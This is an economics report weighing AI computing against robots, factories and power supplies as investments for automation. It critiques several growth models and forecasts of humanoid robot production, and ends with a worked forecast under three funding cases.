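Someone with $1 billion to spend on automation could buy servers, robots or robot factories. Servers would probably earn money soonest, since customers already pay for AI. But a warehouse owner with an excellent AI and no robots would still have to employ people to move boxes, even after buying a second AI.

### The equal-returns rule

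An investor should move money from the investment that earns less to the one that earns more, until the last dollar in each earns the same after depreciation. If computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, the rate assumed in Epoch AI's automation model, *GATE* (2025), and a factory loses 5%, a dollar spent on chips must bring in about 25 cents more a year than a dollar spent on a factory.

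The last dollar invested may return far less than the average one. A company's first server might do the work of a hundred people, while its thousandth might add nothing. How fast the return falls depends on how easily cognitive and physical work can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution (σ). At an elasticity of zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other.

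Suppose a company has $1 million of computing and $1 million of machines, which wear out equally fast, and an extra dollar of either earns 40 cents a year. The company then buys more computing (C) but no more machines (M). In the formula economists usually use for this,

return on computing / return on machines = (M/C)^(1/σ)

The table shows what one more dollar of each would earn.

| Computing | Machines | Extra dollar of computing, σ = 2 | Extra dollar of machines, σ = 2 | Extra dollar of computing, σ = 0.6 | Extra dollar of machines, σ = 0.6 |
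|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| $2 million | $1 million | $0.34 | $0.48 | $0.21 | $0.67 |
| $4 million | $1 million | $0.30 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $0.98 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $0.26 | $0.83 | $0.03 | $1.39 |

When the elasticity is 0.6, extra computing soon earns almost nothing, and however many chips the company buys, its output can never exceed 2.8 times the original level. Those chips also make machines much more valuable, so the company should shift spending to machines quickly. When the elasticity is 2, extra computing keeps earning at least 20 cents on the dollar. The company should still buy some machines, but it loses much less if it gets the split wrong.

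### What the first servers and robots would earn

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a server would pay for itself in about a week and a $30,000 robot in about six weeks. The robot estimate is based on nearly 8,760 hours of work a year at $30 an hour, or about $260,000. The server estimate looks too short. The server, which costs $425,000 including data-centre space, does the work of 130 people, and elsewhere in the post he values that work at $70,000 a year per person. The total is $9.1 million a year, which would cover the cost in about 17 days. The one-week estimate may date from before May 2026, when he recalibrated his computing costs.

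A robot also needs computing. One that works around the clock in place of four people needs about $13,000 of server at Binder's prices, which lengthens its payback to between eight and nine weeks. Because robots need servers too, expensive computing would not make them the better investment. If AI needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, a server doing office work would take nearly six months to pay for itself, and a robot with its share of a server would take more than seven months. It is quite possible that AI will need that much, since Binder's figure is the middle of a range in which the highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest.

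These payback times apply to the first purchases, when the work is still priced at human wages. Like Forethought's five-month figure for a robot, they also leave out the cost of new factories. Applying the equal-returns rule requires estimating how long such returns would last, and for office work they may not last very long. At 130 people per server, replacing 100 million office workers would take about 770,000 servers, costing $327 billion. The five large technology companies invested more than that in 2025, though not all of it in servers. Replacing 100 million manual workers would take 25 million robots and the same amount of computing, for a total of nearly $1.1 trillion, excluding the cost of building robot factories.

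Once AI had taken over the office work, further computing would have to earn its return from other uses, perhaps research. Those uses might be very valuable, but investors couldn't estimate their value from today's wages. But if AI needed ten times as much computing to do the office work, investors could put $3.3 trillion into servers before running out of office jobs to automate.

### Epoch AI's case for $25 trillion

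*GATE* calculates how much the world would invest in AI if a single planner made all the decisions. The planner spends part of the world's output on chips, chip factories, data centres and research, which increases effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements). Some of this compute trains more capable models, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. This raises output, so the planner has more to invest the following year. The planner also invests in ordinary capital, and chooses the investment path that maximises the value of people's consumption over time.

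With the standard settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that the potential gain from full automation is most of the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers now earn. By that reasoning, spending $25 trillion would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by more than about six months. The five large technology companies actually invested $381 billion that year, about 1.5% of the planner's figure.

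Potlogea and Ho tried two changes that might explain the gap. Companies may capture little of the benefit of their research, so the first change made the planner treat research spending as a tenth as effective as it really is. This hardly changed investment in the first year, perhaps because it affects research and not chip purchases. The second made the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the changes lowered AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. That is still nearly $16 trillion, about forty times what the five companies spent.

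Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, or may be following one another. Physical tasks that require robots might also cost more to automate than they do in the model. They accept that the model could be wrong in ways investors can see, but they still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

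It is weak evidence. With the same standard settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner can also borrow as much as it needs and has no competitors. A real company that spent trillions on chips might see competitors cut the price of AI before it recovered the money.

Even if the total were right, it couldn't be used to divide the money between chips and robots, because the model contains no robots. The model ranks tasks by how much computing they need, without distinguishing manual from cognitive work. Once AI can lay bricks, the planner in the model can get more bricklaying by running more chips, without building any robots. The model does include machines and buildings, but its formula fixes their share of income in advance. If that share is a third, a common textbook value,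 and land is left out, computing earns $2 for every $1 that machines and buildings earn once AI does all the work. That ratio follows from the formula and doesn't depend on what robots cost, so neither 24% nor 15% is a suitable investment share for the autonomous sector.

### Whether growth follows computing

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how much computing alone can grow an economy in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy, and supplementary work, such as crafts. Without more bottleneck work, output can't keep growing unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He proves that, under these assumptions, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work and output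 grows at the same rate as computing.

Suppose each unit of output needs one hour of office work and one hour of physical work. AI uses 1 unit of computing for the office work and 9 for the physical work. With 100 units of computing, it can make 10 units of output, and with 200, 20 units. Human labor doesn't limit output, so doubling the computing doubles the output.

Restrepo's result doesn't support putting all the money into chips, because he defines computing broadly. For physical work, he treats it as a bundle of energy and computing, and he assumes that computer systems can control whatever machines they need. His formula doesn't include the machines. If investors bought only chips, they would expand only one part of the bundle, and the result would no longer hold.

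Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find it hard to do things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup. Bara therefore assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones, and that AI cannot do some of them at any price. If β is the weight of physical work in production, then

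growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × (growth of labour + growth of labour's productivity)

If physical work has a weight of one half and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by only 10% a year when the number of workers and their tools stay the same. Better tools would add half of the resulting gain in workers' productivity to that growth. Bara concludes that investing in physical productivity may earn more than investing in computing alone.

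In Bara's numerical example, AI can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years but needs about 92 years to take over the physical work. These dates are unreliable because of an apparent mistake in the units. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations a second, but the example treats the same number as a yearly total, making it about 30 million times too low. With the higher figure, AI could do all the cognitive work immediately and take over the physical work after about six years. The example also has only half a million workers, which makes automation look too easy. The growth formula doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

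Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, reach a stronger conclusion without assuming that any cognitive task is hard for AI. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. If the two sectors complement each other and physical output stays fixed, each addition to AI raises total output by less than the one before, and eventually by almost nothing. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare this to improving a baseball player's brain, since even a player with a perfect brain would miss balls that were out of reach.

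Their main setting for the elasticity is 0.6, as in the table above. Nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical work, so they borrowed an estimate of how well machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing. If the true elasticity were above 1, output would keep rising as AI expanded. Their other evidence is mostly about people and earlier software. Generative AI, for example, saved American workers about 1.4% of their time in 2024, which fits the theory but is weak evidence about AI that could run a factory.

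Output can also grow a lot before it saturates. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2, a value they chose for illustration. If the two sectors start out equal in size, unlimited AI would then raise output about elevenfold before growth stopped. With a weight of 0.35, output would rise nearly fivefold.

For an investor, the most important assumption is that physical capital stays fixed. As AI becomes abundant, the return on machines rises, so investors following the equal-returns rule would buy more of them. Kording and Marinescu say physical investment would probably increase, but they expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. They note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. But if AGI could operate cheap robots, the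 supply of human workers would no longer limit the physical sector, which could then grow as fast as factories could build more factories.

Restrepo's result therefore suits a distant future in which investors have supplied every physical input that computing needs. They won't have had time to do that in the first years, so the saturation model suits that period, when the return on additional chips could fall quickly even if output later grew as fast as computing.

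### What the fastest-growing economy would buy

Binder's calculation includes the machines that these models leave out. In the economy that grows fastest, construction and machinery take more than a third of output, while robots take only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, rise from 0.6% of output today to 6.7%, and fabricated metal products rise from 1.0% to 6.4%. Construction, machinery and the two metal industries together make up half of all output, compared with about 7% now.

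The 0.5% understates computing's share of the economy because chipmakers belong to the electronics industry, which accounts for another 6.4% of output. But electronics also go into robots and machine tools. Even if every chip and circuit board went to a data centre, computing would account for only about 7% of output.

Robots need so little of the money because each one does a lot of work for its price. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if machines run day and night. At $30,000 each, the robot bodies would cost $600 billion, and the computing to control them would cost about $260 billion more. Expanding the supply of energy and raw materials is a much bigger job.

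In Binder's calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate by about two fifths, so his statement that the effect would not be significant is too strong. Robots and computing would then also take up a much larger share of output.

The mix also assumes that technology doesn't improve. It includes enough computing to replace today's workers but none for inventing better robots or training better AI, so an investor who expected research to pay well would buy more computing. The mix also describes an economy that is already automated, while today's economy has far more computing and far fewer capable robots than it would need to grow at the maximum rate. For some time, then, an extra dollar could earn much more in one of the two, computing or robots, than in the other.

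### The case for buying computing first

Money spent on AI could make every robot built later more valuable by improving how it is controlled. A robot that can't do the job earns nothing, however cheap it is to make. Binder argues that control has been the main obstacle for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. The general methods behind language models are now improving robot control, and robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

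Income from computing could also pay for some of the later investment in physical automation. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and could earn $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a human professional. Returns like that would draw trillions of dollars into chips. Spending already favors computing, as investment in robotics companies in 2025 was about a ninth of what the five technology companies spent. Forethought likewise expects an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) and to move more slowly.

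In *GATE*, better software raises the output of every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only chips bought later. The same should be true of robots, since an owner can install better AI on an old robot. This weakens the case for waiting to build robots until the AI is perfect, provided the robots' bodies are good enough.

### The case for building early

Factories and power plants can take years to build, so investors who wait until robots work will have to wait again for somewhere to make them. They will also pay more if they all hurry at once. *GATE* includes a formula for this. If the existing capital is K and investors add an amount I in a year, they pay

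I + aI²/(2K)

where a measures how costly it is to rush. Suppose K is $1 trillion, a is 2, and investors want to double the capital. If they do it in one year, they pay $2 trillion. If they add half in each of two years, they pay about $1.4 trillion. The value of a is only an illustration, but the saving comes from starting early and would exist at any value above zero.

Early physical investment is also less risky than it sounds, because much of it has other uses. A power station can supply data centres until the robots are ready, and human workers can operate a new steel mill. Robot bodies are riskier. If the AI turns out to need better hands after investors have built 10 million robots, most of those machines may have to be scrapped. The safest things to build early are therefore power supplies, metal production and general-purpose machine tools, which are also most of what a robot-built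 economy would need.

### How the order changes the start date

Suppose investors have $1 trillion a year to spend, about 3% of US GDP, starting on the day AI can do all office work. If robots also work by that day, spending only on chips for the first year delays the start date by a year. With a self-reproduction rate of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio of 3, the start date comes 0.8 years after that day if all the money goes into factories, and 1.3 years after if half does. If investors buy only chips for a year and then put everything into factories, it comes after 1.8 years.

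The choice is harder if robots need more development. In the table, robots normally start working after two years. Investors either divide their money equally between computing and factories from the first day, or buy only computing until the robots work and then only factories. Early factories use human workers at first and join the autonomous sector when robots take over. The figures ignore wear and the cost of refitting those factories.

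| Order of spending | Robots work after | Start date, factories ready at once | Start date, factories take one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each from the first day | 2 years | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Computing first, with no effect on robots | 2 years | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Computing first, which speeds up robots | 1 year | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| The same, and AI earnings double the factory budget | 1 year | 1.4 | 2.4 |

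If factories could be ready immediately, spending only on computing would bring the start date forward if it got robots working more than about nine months sooner. If factories take a year to build, that spending would have to get robots working more than fifteen months sooner. Long construction times therefore favour early physical investment, even for someone who believes AI is the main thing holding robots back.

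The last row shows that if revenue doubled the money for factories, the computing-first order could win in both columns, though by only about a month when factories take a year. Doubling the money is probably too optimistic. It would mean spending $2 trillion a year, about half of what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, and that would raise construction prices. Investors who had divided their money would also have some AI earnings to reinvest.

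Forecasters should therefore count very little of total "AI investment" towards the start date until robots work, apart from power supplies and factories that the autonomous sector could take over. After that, the share going to physical capital should rise quickly, because extra robots and factories would probably earn more than extra chips. The total should also include the computing that controls the robots, at about $13,000 for each $30,000 body. A forecaster who keeps most of the money in data centres for years after capable robots arrive needs to explain what the extra computing would earn.

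## Checking how fast money can be turned into factories

If investors put as much outside money into robot factories as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, growth in the number of robots will at first depend only on how fast manufacturers can make them. A larger budget will then help only if suppliers can fill larger orders.

### When more money mostly raises prices

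Suppose a country's machine makers sell $100 billion of machinery a year to their ordinary customers. They could make $120 billion worth at today's prices by using idle equipment. Investors in robot factories then start buying machinery too. For simplicity, assume the ordinary customers keep spending $100 billion a year whatever the price.

| Investors spend | Rise in price | Investors get, at today's prices | Ordinary customers get, at today's prices |
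|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | None | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| $40 billion | 17% | $34 billion | $86 billion |
| $80 billion | 50% | $53 billion | $67 billion |
| $160 billion | 117% | $74 billion | $46 billion |

When investors double their budget from $40 billion to $80 billion, they get only 56% more machinery, and other customers would otherwise have bought all of the extra. Real customers would postpone some orders as prices rose, which would leave more for the investors. But nobody could get more than $120 billion of machinery until the industry expanded.

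One way to test whether a forecast has passed this point is to convert its budget for a given year into physical orders and compare them with what suppliers could add to their output by that year. Factory builders can get goods beyond that amount only by outbidding other buyers. Published data would then show delivery times getting longer, and machinery prices rising faster than other prices while deliveries hardly grow.

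Americans spend about $2.7 trillion a year on equipment and business structures. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* gives growth rates of 0.61 for present hours and 0.77 for full capacity within present shifts, which suggests that plants could make roughly a quarter more with the equipment they have. That would add about $680 billion a year, enough to cover the middle case for private funding, $500 billion a year, but not the high case of $1.65 trillion.

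By the same arithmetic as in the table, the high case would raise prices by about 29% and buy what $1.28 trillion buys today. Spending 13% of GDP, Binder's rough ceiling, would double prices and buy what about $2.1 trillion buys today, so it would initially work like an investment share of about 6%. Even this is probably too high, because much of the $2.7 trillion goes on computers and vehicles, and builders need more workers as well as spare equipment to do more work. Imports could help a single country for a while. After the first year or so, how much the money buys depends on how quickly suppliers can expand.

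### How many robots manufacturers could make by 2030

The most detailed estimate for robots comes from Denain and Rivière, who made it for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026. They assume that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 because robots can then do most manual work, that buyers have all the capital they need, and that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter a little later.

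| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They distrust the trend for humanoids because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. So far the trend has nearly held. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as manufacturers made in all of 2025 (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). In August, Counterpoint expected shipments to rise 210% in 2026, to more than 50,000 (TMTPost, *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%*, 2026). At that rate, shipments double about every seven months.

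Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Much of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, so it is still poor evidence of demand from factories.

To estimate what a sudden rise in demand could do, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that had to expand in wartime. A figure of 2.8 in the table means the industry's output multiplied by 2.8 each year.

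| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

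They treat ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable. They assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months and that production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Multiplying annual growth by those ratios for three years gives 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The top of this range looks too high. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years means multiplying production by 5.3 every year, which is faster than any case in the table. The method multiplies an already exceptional growth rate by a ratio taken mostly from industries that had been growing slowly. Wartime governments could also order car companies to make tanks, while robot makers would have to outbid the car companies' customers. But robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table. In the rubber case, the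 United States needed four years to build a new industry from almost nothing, even with ample money.

Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at what manufacturers would need, starting with somewhere to make the robots. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. They think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with ten to twelve normally. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there is quicker. Ford's Louisville plant, for example, switched to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

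Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The floor space figure is an optimistic guess, because it assumes that RoboFab, the robot maker Agility's factory, reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, up from 150 to 500 now. But the guess is plausible, because car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as RoboFab would make robots at that level.

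Parts are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs a precision gear, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. A humanoid needs six, so current production is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. A second type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Both limits assume that all of these reducers go to humanoids. Most other parts are plentiful, though torque sensors and position encoders would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

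Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and manufacturers don't need clean rooms. On current plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030. If demand jumped, it could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. But their parts list is for a fairly simple robot. If makers copied Tesla's newest hands, which have about 50 actuators each, a robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then be enough for only about 2 million to 5 million robots a year.

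Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 million to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid production.

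These figures are a check on the earlier forecasts. Todd thought manufacturers could perhaps make a billion robots a year in under five years. If they were making 15 million a year after three years, they would have to raise output more than sixtyfold in the next two. In AI 2027, the special economic zones are making robots at a rate of 12 million a year twelve months after superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo and colleagues would answer that superintelligent managers could build much faster, which Denain and Rivière don't try to model.

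The limits also cap how much money humanoid makers could use each year. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 500,000 robots cost $15 billion, so until reducer makers expand, spending more than that in a year would mostly raise the price of humanoids. At 10 million robots a year, the industry could absorb $300 billion. An investor with $1 trillion a year would still have to spend most of it on other things, but an autonomous sector mostly needs other things anyway, such as steel, machine tools and power stations.

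### How quickly a whole economy could change what it makes

Binder's simulations cover those other goods. In them, each of 71 American industries can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows, and needs goods from the others to expand. Household consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today. A planner chooses which industries to expand at each moment so that the economy reaches its fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible.

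Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities expand the most slowly of the industries that matter for growth. One reason they expand slowly is that a power station costs a lot for each dollar of electricity it sells. Another is that electricity is already a large part of the economy, so the planner cannot multiply its output by diverting a few goods from other uses, as it can with machinery.

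The table gives the number of years from full automation until electricity output doubles. The savings rate is the share of output that people invest instead of consuming, and the construction lag is an average over buildings and machines. Machines run day and night in every case.

| Savings rate | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
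| About 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Binder considers a doubling time of roughly four to five years most plausible. That is a reasonable reading of the table, but it assumes people save more than they do now. Binder describes 30% as roughly today's rate, but the United States invests only about a fifth of its output, even including government investment. At 20%, doubling takes nearly six years with no lag, and probably more than seven with a half-year lag.

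In the model, the planner can save half of output without anyone having to consume less, because running the existing machines around the clock raises output at once and the planner invests the increase. Without those longer hours, the first doubling would come almost two years later, so running existing equipment longer matters about as much as anything investors could fund.

#### Why construction lags cost so much

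In the table, a one-year lag delays the doubling by about three years because the economy has to build several generations of equipment, one after another. A machine-tool plant has to open before it can equip a steel mill, and the steel mill has to open before it can supply a turbine factory.

Binder's realistic lag averages 0.3 to 0.5 years, assuming half a year for structures and a little over a month for equipment. Half a year is about the best that builders of large industrial plants achieve now, and most factories take one to two years. So the four-to-five-year estimate assumes that robot builders everywhere soon match the fastest human ones. They might, since robots could work at night, but the first plants would go up before there were many robots to help. The overall length of the lag matters more than how it varies by industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* finds a growth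 rate of 0.68 with a separate lag for each industry, and using one lag for all structures and another for all equipment would lower it only to 0.63.

#### Why saving more than 70% doesn't help

In Binder's model, extra investment stops being useful once the savings rate reaches about 70%. Machinery, metals and construction are a small part of today's economy, and at that point they are already expanding as fast as their own equipment allows. Suppose households stopped buying shoes and invested the money instead. The shoe factory can't make turbines, and although closing it would save some electricity and leather, the turbine makers would already be working at full capacity. The extra savings would only raise the price of the turbines they were going to make anyway.

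This is also why scrapping existing capital helps so little in Binder's model, since a demolished house yields building materials but no machine tools. Binder also let households put off buying durable goods, as Americans had to with new cars during the Second World War, but the effect was negligible because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption in his data. Converting car plants could still help robot makers a lot, since the plants have much of what robot makers need, but it wouldn't do much for the electricity supply.

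#### Why the second doubling is faster

With a savings rate of 50% and a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. The economy spends much of the first doubling building up the industries that make capital goods. By the end, its mix of industries is close to the one that grows fastest, so electricity output can then grow at close to the maximum rate.

Economists know this pattern from the turnpike theorem. A planner with a distant goal does best to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there for most of the time, and turn towards the goods people finally want only near the end. Similarly, a driver going a long way will usually take the motorway, even if it means a detour at each end. The theorem holds for almost any goal, so Binder's dates don't depend much on what the planner is trying to maximise. But they do depend on there being a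 planner, and real companies would build some of the wrong plants and might not expand steel production until a shortage had already raised the price.

### Comparing the sector model with the seeding formula

The seeding formula and the sector model give similar dates for the first doubling. In the seeding formula, with an investment share of 13% and a self-reproduction rate of 0.6, total output doubles after 4.5 years and again 1.8 years later. In the sector model, with a savings rate of 50% and a half-year lag, the corresponding times are 4.3 and 2.3 years.

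Some of this agreement is luck, because two differences between the formula and the sector model roughly cancel out. The sector model is sped up by letting every existing mill and machine shop work for the expansion from the first day, whereas the formula starts with no autonomous capital and leaves the old economy as it is. But the sector model is also slowed down because its planner has to correct the mix of industries, which the formula ignores.

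The formula and the sector model disagree about very large budgets. In the formula, more money always brings the doubling date forward. An investment share of 36% gives three years, and putting all of GDP into the autonomous sector would give 1.7. In the sector model, even the highest savings rate can't get below 2.4 years, or 4.1 with a half-year lag. With that lag, raising the savings rate from 30% to 50% brings the date forward by a year, while going from 50% to 70% brings it forward by less than three months. At a 50% savings rate, shortening the lag from a year to six months brings the date forward by a year and a half, so beyond that rate, building faster helps much more than investing more.

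The start date also has a lower limit, because the first factories take time to build. If they take a year, every start date in the seeding table becomes a year later. At a self-reproduction rate of 0.6, an investment share of 13% then reaches the start date after 1.2 years and a share of 1% after 2.7. Thirteen times as much money therefore reaches it a little over twice as fast, instead of eight times as fast. With the two-year construction times common in the West, the dates are 2.2 and 3.7 years. A forecaster can still use the seeding formula for shares of 1% or 2% if they add the first factories' construction time. For larger shares, they should count only the goods that suppliers could deliver.

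A model with 71 industries can also miss a shortage of one small part. Binder's planner treats reducers and a much larger group of machinery products as a single good, so it can't show a shortage of reducers when pumps are plentiful. Denain and Rivière's study does count gears, but it doesn't account for where the electricity will come from.

Binder uses Denain and Rivière's study to check his own figure of over 20 million robots by around the fourth year. If humanoid production grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 million and 10 million a year at the end of 2030, then kept growing at the same rate for another year, the world would have roughly 13 million to 28 million humanoids after four years, which is consistent with his figure. At the rates Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, it would have only 4 million to 8 million. The comparison is loose because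 Binder's robots can be of any type and can help to build each other. It suggests that his early robot numbers are possible if reducer makers expand quickly.

### When organisations set the pace

A company with enough money and a supplier ready to deliver may still have to wait for a permit or for its own managers to decide. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than its abilities will. For example, even if AI found new drugs much faster, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published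 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

For robot factories, the equivalent obstacles would be planning rules, grid connections, safety approval, and managers who prefer to let a competitor go first. Construction times are some evidence that these obstacles matter. Companies in China and the West can buy much the same equipment, yet a factory that takes under a year to build in China takes two years or more in most Western countries. China's dense networks of suppliers and experienced builders probably explain part of the gap, but permits and procedures surely explain some of it too.

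Binder argues that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He calls a few extra years for adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects businesses to take on AI workers much as they take on skilled employees, which is easier than reorganising around a new machine. He points out that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. In the interview with Moorhouse, he defends fast growth even under heavy regulation.

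The first of these arguments works for a calendar date but not for a start date counted from AGI. With an investment share of 1%, the start date is 1.7 years after AGI if factories are ready at once. Three years of hesitation would nearly triple that and matter more than any plausible error in the funding estimate. The comparison with generative AI is also weaker for robots, because an office worker can try a chatbot in an afternoon, while a warehouse owner has to order the robots, wait for them and rearrange the building. Binder himself says the argument is strongest for software.

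Whether a delay happens once or every time somebody builds makes a large difference. A country that takes three years to legalise robot factories loses three years, while one that adds six months to the approval of every plant loses time again with each generation of equipment. In Binder's simulations, with a savings rate of 50%, raising the average lag from half a year to a year moves the first doubling from 4.3 years to 5.8 and the second from 6.6 to 8.4. Growth is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, so Binder is right that delays of this size wouldn't stop it.

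Neither kind of delay has to be permanent. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as things to study and reform, and ask, for example, whether regulators could speed up drug testing. A government worried about a rival might change its rules within months. More money won't get private investors a permit much sooner, but it does let them build in whichever country approves the factory first.

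## A worked forecast under three funding cases

This report's own illustrative forecast assumes that AGI and capable robots both arrive at the start of year zero, and that somebody immediately starts paying for automated factories. It uses a US GDP of $33.0 trillion, a self-reproduction rate (g) of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio (κ) of 3. A year earlier, GDP was $31.1 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026). Using that figure would lower the dollar sums by about 6% but wouldn't change any dates, because the formulas use shares of GDP.

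In the lowest case, AI companies spend their spare cash, 0.1% of GDP or $33 billion a year. That is nearly five times what Anthropic would have left over in a year at its early-2026 rate, so even this case assumes AI companies become more profitable. The middle case is a private investment boom of 1% of GDP, or $330 billion a year, which is less than half of what the five large technology companies are expected to invest in 2026. In the highest case, a government mobilises 13% of GDP, or $4.3 trillion a year, slightly more than Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing together. Each sum is the total from every source, so the cases are alternatives and can't be added together.

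### From a yearly sum to a date

The boom case takes four steps on a calculator.

1. Multiply κ by g, which gives 1.8, and divide by the investment share of 0.01. The result is 180.
2. For the doubling date, add 1 and take the natural logarithm, which is 5.20. Dividing by g gives 8.7 years.
3. For the start date, use a hundredth of 180, because the sector needs only 1% as much capital. The logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03, and dividing by g gives 1.7 years.
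4. For growth in the first year, work out the capital after twelve months, which is (0.01/0.6) × (e^0.6 − 1), or 1.4% of GDP. Dividing by κ gives extra output of just under 0.5% of GDP.

| Case | Yearly sum | Start date | Doubling date | Output added in the first year | Total spent by the doubling date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' spare cash (0.1%) | $33 billion | 4.9 | 12.5 | 0.05% of GDP | $0.4 trillion |
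| Private boom (1%) | $330 billion | 1.7 | 8.7 | 0.5% of GDP | $2.9 trillion |
| State-scale mobilisation (13%) | $4.3 trillion | 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.9% of GDP | $19 trillion |

The 5.9% is higher than the 4.3 points that the θ/κ rule gives for the first day, because the new factories start adding capital of their own during the year. The mobilisation costs nearly seven times as much as the boom and doubles output about four years sooner.

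Nobody could detect the boom in its first year from GDP alone. BEA first estimated US growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% four weeks later (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). That 0.9-point revision is nearly twice the growth that $330 billion of robot factories would add.
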